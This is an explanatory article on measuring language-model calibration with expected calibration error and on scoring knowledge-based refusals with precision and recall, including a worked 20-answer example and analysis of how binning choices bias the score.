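# Expected calibration error and refusal precision and recall as measures of whether a language model knows what it knows

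## Confidence, correctness and refusal

Expected calibration error (ECE) and refusal precision and recall measure how well a language model's behaviour matches the limits of its knowledge. A model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, but it might warn the reader by attaching a level of confidence to its answer or by declining to answer. ECE evaluates the confidence levels, and refusal precision and recall evaluate the refusals.

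Both ideas are older than language models. Glenn Brier published a score for probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950, and in 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Developers of language models have been slow to report either kind of figure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the nine gave a calibration result, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They caution that their review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

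### Grading an answer

Both measures require grading the model's responses. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, and graded responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one of its examples, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's football World Cup. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer, Wout Weghorst, and nothing that contradicts it. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, as is a response that names Weghorst but adds, even tentatively, that van Dijk may have scored too. A response is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or advice to look the match up online. Most other researchers call this refusal or abstention.

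Under the rule about hedging, a model gets no credit for expressing doubt in a wrong answer, so its doubt affects the scores only through its confidence figure or a refusal.

SimpleQA uses another language model to grade each response against a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with two grades. They also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, mostly because the wording is ambiguous, reputable sources conflict or more than one answer is right. Exact string matching takes less compute than grading with a model, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs from the reference.

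Errors in grading answers distort any score of confidence, and they would distort a score of refusals in the same way. In the pilot experiment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), two models answered 300 questions and stated a probability that each answer was correct. The experimenters then used exact-match grades to choose rules for adjusting those probabilities. On 141 of the answers, the adjusted probabilities did better than the raw ones by exact-match grades but worse by human grades. With a cut-off of 0.5 for accepting an answer, the chosen rules accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the raw probabilities did, and rejected only 2.8 more wrong ones. A further test on 144 answers found a smaller difference in the same direction.

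### Refusals and forced answers

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts a model's reasons for declining to answer by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. A question may be too ambiguous to answer, or ask for something nobody could know. It may have a good answer that the model is likely to get wrong. Or the model should decline because an answer could compromise someone's safety or privacy.

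Here, "refusal" means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. Declining because a request seems harmful or forbidden is a policy refusal, which is not evidence of what the model knows. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the chemistry. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues for leaving policy refusals to safety benchmarks because including them in capability scores would confound safety with capability.

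Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals can be hard to tell apart, because the wording of a response does not always reveal the reason behind it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares how models with inspectable internals represent the two, and concludes that both rest on a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a form specific to each type. Its evidence comes from controlled, single-turn prompts. The simplest way to avoid confusing the two is to test with questions that no policy would forbid, such as most trivia questions.

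Some responses fall between answering and refusing. Wen and colleagues give the example of a model that says it cannot answer and then guesses, which they call partial abstention. Under the SimpleQA rules, such a response is correct if the guess is right and incorrect otherwise.

A full refusal leaves no answer to grade, which makes it hard to tell whether the model was right to refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore test the model in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the refused questions, with new instructions that remove the option of refusing. The refusal probably spared the user an error if this forced answer is wrong, and probably deprived them of a correct answer if it is right.

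"Probably" is needed because a forced answer is imperfect evidence. It comes from a different prompt and is usually a single answer sampled with some randomness, so a model that is right one time in three may happen to be right on the second pass. The method also needs a reference answer to grade against. Some of the questions that Pan and colleagues wanted to use came with passages that deliberately lacked the answer or contradicted themselves, so those questions had no correct forced answer. They had to mix in an equal number of ordinary questions to compute their score.

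### Where a confidence figure comes from

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct. Researchers usually get it in one of four ways.

They can read it from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string:

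$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn, given the question and the tokens already written. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to make lengths comparable. The product is also the probability of only one particular wording. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer but split the probability between them, so the method works best on multiple-choice questions where the model only has to produce a letter.

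Researchers can ask a model how confident it is. Wei and colleagues told models to give their best guess along with their confidence as a percentage. This verbalized confidence is available from any model that can follow the instruction, including those whose developers keep token probabilities private.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model judge its own answers. They showed it a question and an answer it had produced, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

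Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by how often its answers agree across repeated samples. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

These methods can give different results for the same model. Wei and colleagues found that verbalized confidence was consistently higher than accuracy, but for OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. The prompt also affects the result. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) tended to be near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and that adding examples improved its calibration. A calibration result therefore describes a model together with a method of extracting its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense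 ask evaluators to state which signal they tested, and point out that ordinary users see only the text and so rely on verbalized confidence and behaviour such as hedging or refusing.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate ways, usually illustrated with weather forecasts. One is calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as calibrated if the event happens on a share $p$ of the occasions when the forecast was $p$. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

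If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this case to argue that calibration is only a minimal requirement. A forecaster who announces 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also calibrated, and far more useful.

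Unlike the first forecaster, the second has discrimination, the ability to separate the days when it will rain from the days when it won't. A language model has discrimination if its confidence, or refusal, separates right answers from wrong ones.

Forecasts much like the constant one exist in practice. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa* (2024) compares several methods near Niamey, Niger, over the rainy seasons of 2011 to 2019. One method uses how often it rained in the same month of earlier years as its forecast. It was excellently calibrated but had no real ability to discriminate. Forecasts built on a neural network were also well calibrated, and they discriminated considerably better than the others.

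Discrimination can also exist without calibration. Suppose a third forecaster announces 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry day. The numbers are badly wrong as probabilities, but anyone who kept a record for a month would learn that "60%" means rain and "50%" means no rain, and could correct the forecasts with a conversion table. No such table could help with the forecaster who announces 30% every day, because that forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

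The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure of discrimination, depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance performance is 0.5. Raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can change calibration, which depends on the confidence values themselves.

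A refusal doesn't come with a numerical confidence, so it is mainly a test of discrimination, meaning whether the model refuses the questions it would have got wrong. The refusal rate doesn't measure this. Pan and colleagues note that a more cautious prompt can raise the rate without making the model any better at picking out the questions it does not know.

### Twenty invented answers

The invented data below show 20 forced answers from an imaginary model, grouped by confidence. Every worked calculation in the following sections uses these data.

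| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 7 |

The model gets 13 of the 20 answers right, an accuracy of 0.65, while its mean confidence is 0.765, so it is overconfident overall. It is underconfident at 0.85, where all four answers are correct, and at 0.30, where one of the two is. This example is small so that it can be worked through by hand, and a real model would need far more than twenty answers to judge.

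Each model must answer every question, including those it would have refused if it could, so that every question has both a confidence and a grade. Otherwise, the model would be selecting its own sample. Ravikumar warns that a model which answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, and that the extent of this selection varies widely. Among the eight models in the original SimpleQA results, the share of questions not attempted ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%.

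An evaluator needs only the confidences and the grades to compute ECE. The evaluator groups answers of similar confidence, measures the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, and averages these gaps. Refusal precision and recall do not use the confidences, but they depend on which of the 20 questions the model refused when it was free to, which the table does not show. If the model should have refused every question it got wrong when forced to answer, there are seven such questions here. Precision is then the share of the model's refusals that were on those seven questions, and recall is the share of the seven that it refused.

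## How expected calibration error is computed

ECE estimates the average gap between a model's confidence and its real chance of being correct. That chance is invisible in a single answer, which is simply right or wrong. With thousands of answers at exactly 0.95, the share of correct ones would reveal it, but a confidence read from token probabilities might be 0.9137, a value that occurs once in the whole test. Evaluators therefore pool answers with similar confidence:

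1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are correct.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two. This is the bin's gap.
5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all the answers, and add up the results.

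As a formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\Bigr|$$

$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} y_i \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} c_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $M$ the number of bins. $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is its size. For answer $i$, $c_i$ is the confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Empty bins add nothing. The score runs from 0, when confidence matches accuracy in every bin, to 1, when a model is certain of every answer and always wrong.

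The table applies this to the 20 invented answers, using ten bins of equal width. A round bracket excludes the boundary value and a square bracket includes it, so 0.30 belongs to the bin (0.2, 0.3]. Five of the ten bins are empty.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.0] | 8 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
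| (0.8, 0.9] | 4 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| (0.6, 0.7] | 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| (0.5, 0.6] | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| (0.2, 0.3] | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| ECE | | | | | | 0.215 |

Counting answers gives the same number. Eight answers at 0.95 should include 7.6 correct ones, and the model got six right, a shortfall of 1.6. Four answers at 0.85 should include 3.4 correct ones, and the model got all four right, a surplus of 0.6. The other groups have shortfalls of 1.6 (at 0.65) and 0.1 (at 0.55) and a surplus of 0.4 (at 0.30). The sizes of these gaps add up to 4.3 answers, and 4.3 divided by the total of 20 answers is 0.215.

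### From classifiers to language models

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) to test ways of correcting the probabilities from a classifier that predicts one of two outcomes. In each of ten bins, they compared the mean predicted probability with how often the outcome occurred. Later work usually cites their next paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which has the same formula. They wrote there only that the predictions were "sorted and partitioned" into bins, which could mean bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of predictions. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), along with another about how to treat classifiers with more than two classes.

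The version of ECE in common use is the one used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). They studied classifiers that might choose among 100 or 1,000 classes and give each a probability. They kept only the probability of the class that the network chose, and checked whether the choice was right. They grouped these probabilities into equal-width bins, 15 of them in their results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an older design with five layers. The deeper network was more accurate but much too confident. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced the deeper network's ECE to 1.3%. By 2019, Nixon and colleagues were calling ECE the default measure of calibration in both research and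 industry.

The ECE formula is the same for language models as for classifiers. A graded answer replaces the chosen class, and the confidence can be verbalized, read from token probabilities or obtained in any other way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the difficulty is in defining these two inputs when a question has many valid answers. Both were easy to define in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), where the models judged claims true or false. On 187 scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 23.5%. A confidence score that combined the model's token probabilities with the consistency of its explanations lowered the ECE to 12.9%.

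### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots each bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis, showing the gap between the two in each bin before the gaps are averaged. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it.

With ten equal-width bins, the 20 answers give five points: (0.95, 0.75), (0.85, 1.00), (0.65, 0.25), (0.55, 0.50) and (0.30, 0.50). The vertical distance from each point to the diagonal is the bin's gap. The diagram shows that the model is overconfident at 0.65 and underconfident at 0.85, which a reader could not learn from the ECE of 0.215 alone.

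However, Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. The points at 0.95 and 0.30 are both 0.20 from the diagonal, but the point at 0.95 represents eight answers and adds 0.080 to the ECE, while the point at 0.30 represents two and adds 0.020. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidence above the diagram, which shows these counts.

### Fewer bins can hide errors

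Suppose the evaluator uses five equal-width bins instead of ten. The answers with confidence 0.95 and 0.85 now fall in the same bin, (0.8, 1.0], which holds 12 answers with a mean confidence of 0.917 and an accuracy of 10/12, or 0.833. The gap is 0.083, and its weighted contribution is 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.050. In separate bins, the two groups contributed 0.080 + 0.030 = 0.110. The other groups are still in separate bins, so the ECE falls by 0.060, from 0.215 to 0.155.

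The answers and confidences are the same under both binnings. At 0.95 confidence, the model got 1.6 fewer answers right than perfect calibration would give, and at 0.85 it got 0.6 more. In separate bins these errors add up to 2.2 answers, but in a shared bin they partly cancel, leaving 1.0. Nixon and colleagues list this cancellation among the faults of ECE, because a method can appear to improve calibration when it has only moved opposite errors into the same bin.

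With a single bin, the ECE is the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, 0.765 − 0.65 = 0.115. It falls by a further 0.040 because the surplus of 0.4 from the two answers at 0.30 now cancels some of the shortfall elsewhere. Merging groups that are all overconfident or all underconfident does not change the ECE. For example, the answers at 0.65 and 0.55 are both overconfident, so the ECE is still 0.155 when three equal-width bins put them together.

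For these answers, using two to six equal-width bins gives a score of 0.155. With seven or more, a bin boundary falls between 0.85 and 0.95, and the score rises to 0.215. Real confidences usually take many more values, so the score can change at many more points.

However these answers are grouped, the expected calibration error is at least 0.115, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel as much as possible when all the answers are in one bin. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) proved a matching lower bound for the true calibration error. To calculate it, they add up the model's confidence in each wrong answer and, separately, 1 minus its confidence in each right answer. They divide each sum by the total number of answers and take the difference. Here the two results are 4.7/20 = 0.235 and 2.4/20 = 0.120, so the bound is also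 0.115.

### Equal-mass bins and tied confidences

Equal-width bins can hold very different numbers of answers. Neural networks tend to give most predictions a confidence near 1, and Nixon and colleagues observe that one or two bins then determine most of the score. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tests language models that take audio input, uses them because equal-width bins with few answers give noisy estimates of accuracy. The two kinds of bin can give noticeably different scores for the same answers, with differences of up to 0.037 in *Rescaling confidence* (2026).

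To make equal-mass bins, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups whose sizes differ by at most one. This works well when every confidence is different. The 20 answers have only five distinct confidences, so cutting them into four bins of five means splitting two groups whose members have the same confidence but different grades. One of the four answers at 0.65 goes into the lowest bin and three into the next. Three of the eight answers at 0.95 go into the third bin and five into the highest. (The cut also splits the answers at 0.85, but all four are correct, so it makes no difference which go where.)

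The sort does not determine which of the tied answers come first. These are the two extreme orderings:

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy (lowest ECE) | Gap | Accuracy (highest ECE) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.30, two at 0.55, one at 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Three at 0.65, two at 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Two at 0.85, three at 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
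| Five at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| ECE | | | 0.115 | | 0.225 |

Each bin holds a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is the plain average of the four gaps. In the ordering with the lowest score, the one answer at 0.65 in the bottom bin is wrong, and two of the three answers at 0.95 in the third bin are correct. Every bin is then overconfident, so there are no underconfident bins to offset the others, and the score is the same as with one bin. In the ordering with the highest score, the bottom bin gets the only correct answer at 0.65, and the third bin gets three correct answers at 0.95. Both wrong answers at 0.95 then fall in the top bin and lower its accuracy to 0.60.

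The result, 0.225, is higher than the score with ten equal-width bins. The ordering separates right answers from wrong ones with the same confidence, which creates gaps that don't reflect anything about the model. If the tied answers are ordered randomly, the average score is 0.150, with the lowest score occurring about 40% of the time and the highest about 9%. Some sorting routines leave ties in their original order, so the ECE then depends on the order of the questions in the file.

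An evaluator can keep answers with the same confidence in one bin by placing the boundaries at the quartiles of confidence, here 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. The bins then no longer hold equal numbers of answers. If answers at a boundary go in the bin below it, three bins are occupied, with eight, four and eight answers, and the ECE is 0.175. If they go in the bin above, four bins are occupied, with four, four, four and eight answers, and the ECE is 0.205.

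Ties like these are common in verbalized confidence because models tend to output the same few values. An evaluator who uses equal-mass bins for verbalized confidence should therefore report how the calculation handles ties.

### Other choices in the calculation

There is no agreed number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular setting, but many language model papers use ten. Software defaults also differ, with 10 in TorchUncertainty's source code, 15 in TorchMetrics according to Lightning AI's *Calibration Error* page, 20 in PyHealth and 50 in MAPIE. With equal-width bins, all four defaults give 0.215 for the 20 answers, but their results can differ on real data. With more bins, overconfidence and underconfidence are less likely to cancel out within a bin, but each bin holds fewer answers,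 so chance affects the gaps more and biases the estimate.

The calculation also needs a rule for values on the boundary between two bins. Guo and colleagues put them in the lower bin, so 0.30 goes with 0.25. *MedML*, a project that predicts which children with COVID-19 will need hospital care, puts them in the upper bin, so 0.30 goes with 0.35. If a language model often states confidences of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, Guo's rule groups 0.85 with 0.90, while the MedML rule groups it with 0.80.

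Taken literally, Guo's rule leaves a confidence of exactly 0 without a bin. This didn't matter for Guo's classifiers, whose most probable class always has a probability above 0, but a language model can say that it is 0% confident. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating a language model's confidence, includes 0 in the lowest bin. For the methods in which the model states its own confidence, the paper computes ECE only over responses that contain a valid confidence figure, but still counts the other responses towards accuracy.

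Some implementations compare accuracy with the midpoint of the bin instead of the mean confidence. RefusalBench, a benchmark of when models decline to answer, does this. With midpoints, the boundary rule affects the ECE even for the 20 answers. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.220 under Guo's rule, which puts the two answers at 0.30 in a bin with a midpoint of 0.25, and 0.210 under the other rule, which puts them in a bin with a midpoint of 0.35. Midpoints can also penalize perfect calibration. A model that is always certain and always right has a gap of 0.05, because the midpoint of the top bin is 0.95.

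A less common option is to compare each answer's confidence with its bin's accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues show that the resulting score is always at least as high as the one computed from the bin's mean confidence, because confidences above and below the bin's accuracy no longer cancel out. For the 20 answers in one bin, the score is 0.205 instead of 0.115.

The last choice is how to combine the gaps. Standard ECE averages their absolute values. An evaluator can also square the gaps, average the squares using the same weights, and take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. With ten equal-width bins, this raises the score for the 20 answers from 0.215 to 0.238. Roelofs and colleagues prefer this version because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm.

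Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.40, from the four answers at 0.65. The measure suits applications where the worst case matters most, but a single bin with few answers can determine it. Guo and colleagues tested a network on ten classes of pictures and, after applying one correction method, found an ECE of 0.54% and a maximum error of 72.64%. They describe the maximum as very sensitive to the bins and less suitable for small test sets.

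Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same settings. To interpret a reported "ECE = 0.155", the reader needs to know the number and type of bins.

### Why researchers still use it

ECE is in units of probability, so a score of 0.215 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 21.5 percentage points across bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Readers can understand this without having studied statistics, and can check it against a reliability diagram made from the same bins.

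Expected calibration error also measures calibration alone. Nixon and colleagues wanted a single number that did this so they could compare methods. This is one reason they did not settle for the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, so it can improve even when calibration does not.

Finally, once each answer has a confidence and a grade, computing ECE takes a few lines of code and no further queries to the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECE depends on the number of bins, but report it because it is easy to interpret and is a standard baseline in earlier work.

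## What mathematics and simulation show about binning

Depending on the bins, the 20 invented answers had an ECE anywhere from 0.115 to 0.225. What an evaluator wants to know is the true calibration error that these scores estimate:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,c - P(\text{correct}\mid c)\Bigr|$$

Here $c$ is the confidence of a randomly drawn answer, and $P(\text{correct}\mid c)$ is the share of answers with exactly that confidence which would be correct in an endless test. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all answers the model might give.

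Binning can make the estimate lower than this value, because opposite errors can cancel within wide bins, or higher, because bins with few answers add gaps due to chance.

### Wide bins lower the score

With unlimited data, chance no longer affects the binned score, but errors of opposite sign within a bin can still cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the binned score then never exceeds the true calibration error, whatever the bins. This is because a bin's gap is the absolute value of its average signed error, which can't be larger than the average of the absolute errors.

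Kumar and colleagues show that, for any set of bins, a model whose confidence varies continuously can have a binned score of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. Suppose that all of a model's confidences lie between 0.45 and 0.55, in a single bin. The model is always right at half of the exact values and always wrong at the other half, and the two kinds are thoroughly mixed. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the binned score is 0, yet every confidence is off by about 0.5.

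Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recalibrated it on 20,000 pictures, used another 5,000 to set equal-mass bins, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 more. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice as high. They used the version of the score that squares the gaps, and found the same pattern with ordinary ECE. However, a score can also rise as bins shrink for reasons other than cancellation.

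### Small bins raise the score

Imagine a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of $m$ answers, each with confidence $p$ and a real chance $p$ of being correct. The share that turns out correct varies by luck, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Unless $m$ is very small, this share roughly follows a bell curve, and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, or about 0.8. The bin's average gap is therefore

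$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc} - p\bigr| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has a measured ECE above zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Suppose the model's confidences are all close to 0.8 and the evaluator uses 15 equal-mass bins. With 200 test answers, each bin holds about 13, and the average ECE is 0.087. With 2,000 answers it is 0.028, and with 20,000 it is 0.009. Splitting the 200 answers into 50 bins instead raises the average ECE to about 0.16.

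If the number of bins grows as fast as the number of answers, a larger test does not bring a perfectly calibrated model's expected ECE down to zero. Suppose every answer has its own bin and the model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8. Each of those answers has a gap of 0.2 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so the average gap is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, however many answers there are. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "noise floor". It proves that a perfectly calibrated model's expected score stays above some fixed positive number if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of answers in each stays limited. The paper's version of ECE weights bins by width instead of by number of answers, but the example of one answer per bin shows that the standard version has a floor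 too.

The ECE of 0.215 for the 20 invented answers could be partly or entirely luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gave the same 20 confidences, so that each answer at 0.95 had a 95% chance of being right, and so on. Calculated over every possible outcome with ten equal-width bins, its ECE would average about 0.15 and would be 0.215 or higher about 9% of the time. The 20 answers are therefore weak evidence that the imaginary model is miscalibrated, even though its reliability diagram looks terrible.

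An evaluator can run the same check on any reported ECE by keeping the real confidences, randomly marking each answer right or wrong with its confidence as the probability of being right, and computing the ECE of each simulated test. If the real ECE is typical of the simulated ones, the test has not shown any miscalibration.

### The best number of bins

An evaluator has to trade one error against the other. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a limit on each. For $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ answers, they show that the average distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

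$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

Adding bins shrinks the left-hand term, which accounts for cancellation, but increases the right-hand term, which accounts for luck. $L$ limits how fast real accuracy can change with confidence, so if two confidences differ by 0.01, their accuracies differ by at most $0.01L$. Without such a limit, right and wrong answers could alternate within a bin, as in the example above, and the cancellation would have no bound.

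The sum is smallest when $B$ is proportional to the cube root of $n$. So if 15 bins are right for 2,000 answers, about seven are right for 200 and 30 for 16,000. Whether 15 is right for 2,000 depends on $L$, which the evaluator does not know.

With the best number of bins, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many answers, compared with 100 times as many for the sampling error in plain accuracy. Futami and Fujisawa prove a similar result for equal-mass bins. They also show that a smoother relationship between confidence and accuracy would not make the bound shrink faster, because binning cannot make use of the smoothness.

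A reported ECE can be too high or too low, so a reader can't correct for these errors by assuming either one. Futami and Fujisawa point out that ECE on average overestimates the binned error that unlimited data would give, and that this binned error underestimates the true error.

### The true error can jump

The true calibration error is itself fragile, so more data would not solve every problem. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) illustrates this with two equally common questions. A model gives 0.5 confidence on both, but always gets one right and the other wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers at 0.5 are correct.

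If the model's confidence is instead 0.51 on the question it gets right and 0.49 on the one it gets wrong, each value belongs to a single question and is 0.49 away from the real accuracy of 1 or 0. The true calibration error rises from 0 to 0.49, even though each confidence moved by only 0.01, and in the right direction. The Brier score, by contrast, improves slightly, from 0.250 to 0.240.

Binned expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.49 and gets them all wrong, and gives the other half with confidence 0.51 and gets them all right. With 5 or 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0. With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

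Such jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* also compares binned ECE with a smoothed score that cannot jump, and finds that the two stay close for pretrained image classifiers.

### No estimator works for every model

A better estimator than ECE might seem to be the answer, but there is a limit on what any estimator can do without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the limit precisely, adapting an earlier theorem. It concerns the squared version of the true calibration error, and it applies if the model's possible confidences fill some interval, however narrow, around a value $c$. For any estimator, the worst-case distance between its average result and the truth is then at least

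$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

This value is 0.125 when $c$ is 0.5. The formula does not include the number of answers, so a larger test does not reduce this value.

The number comes from comparing two imaginary models whose confidences all fall in a tiny interval around 0.5 and never repeat. One model has an even chance of being right on every answer, so its squared calibration error is practically 0. The other is always right at some confidence values and always wrong at others, with the two kinds of value finely mixed, so its squared calibration error is about 0.25. In both cases, the evaluator sees a scatter of right and wrong answers. An estimator that gives the same average result for both models must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them.

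For any single model, a good estimator still approaches the true calibration error as the test grows, but no fixed number of answers is enough for every model. A guarantee for a test of a given size therefore needs an assumption, usually that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. Kumar and colleagues note that evaluators cannot verify such an assumption in practice.

### Simulations with a known true error

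Roelofs and colleagues measured how far ECE is from the true calibration error under more realistic conditions. They used the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence level. These two curves define a simulated model whose true calibration error can be calculated. They then drew a sample of answers from this model and computed the sample's ECE, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the average ECE with the true error.

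One simulation used a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences. Over a million tests of 200 answers each, scored with 15 equal-width bins, the model's expected calibration error was consistently well above zero. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, because a bin's measured gap cannot be negative and chance can only increase it from zero. When two models are compared, this tends to shrink the apparent advantage of the better calibrated one.

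In the simulations, equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned scores. The advantage was largest for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most answers had confidences near 1 and so fell into the top equal-width bin. The best number of bins also grew with the size of the test set, consistent with the theory.

Another simulation estimated how many answers are needed to detect miscalibration, using a test that a perfectly calibrated model would fail only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which is between these two sizes.

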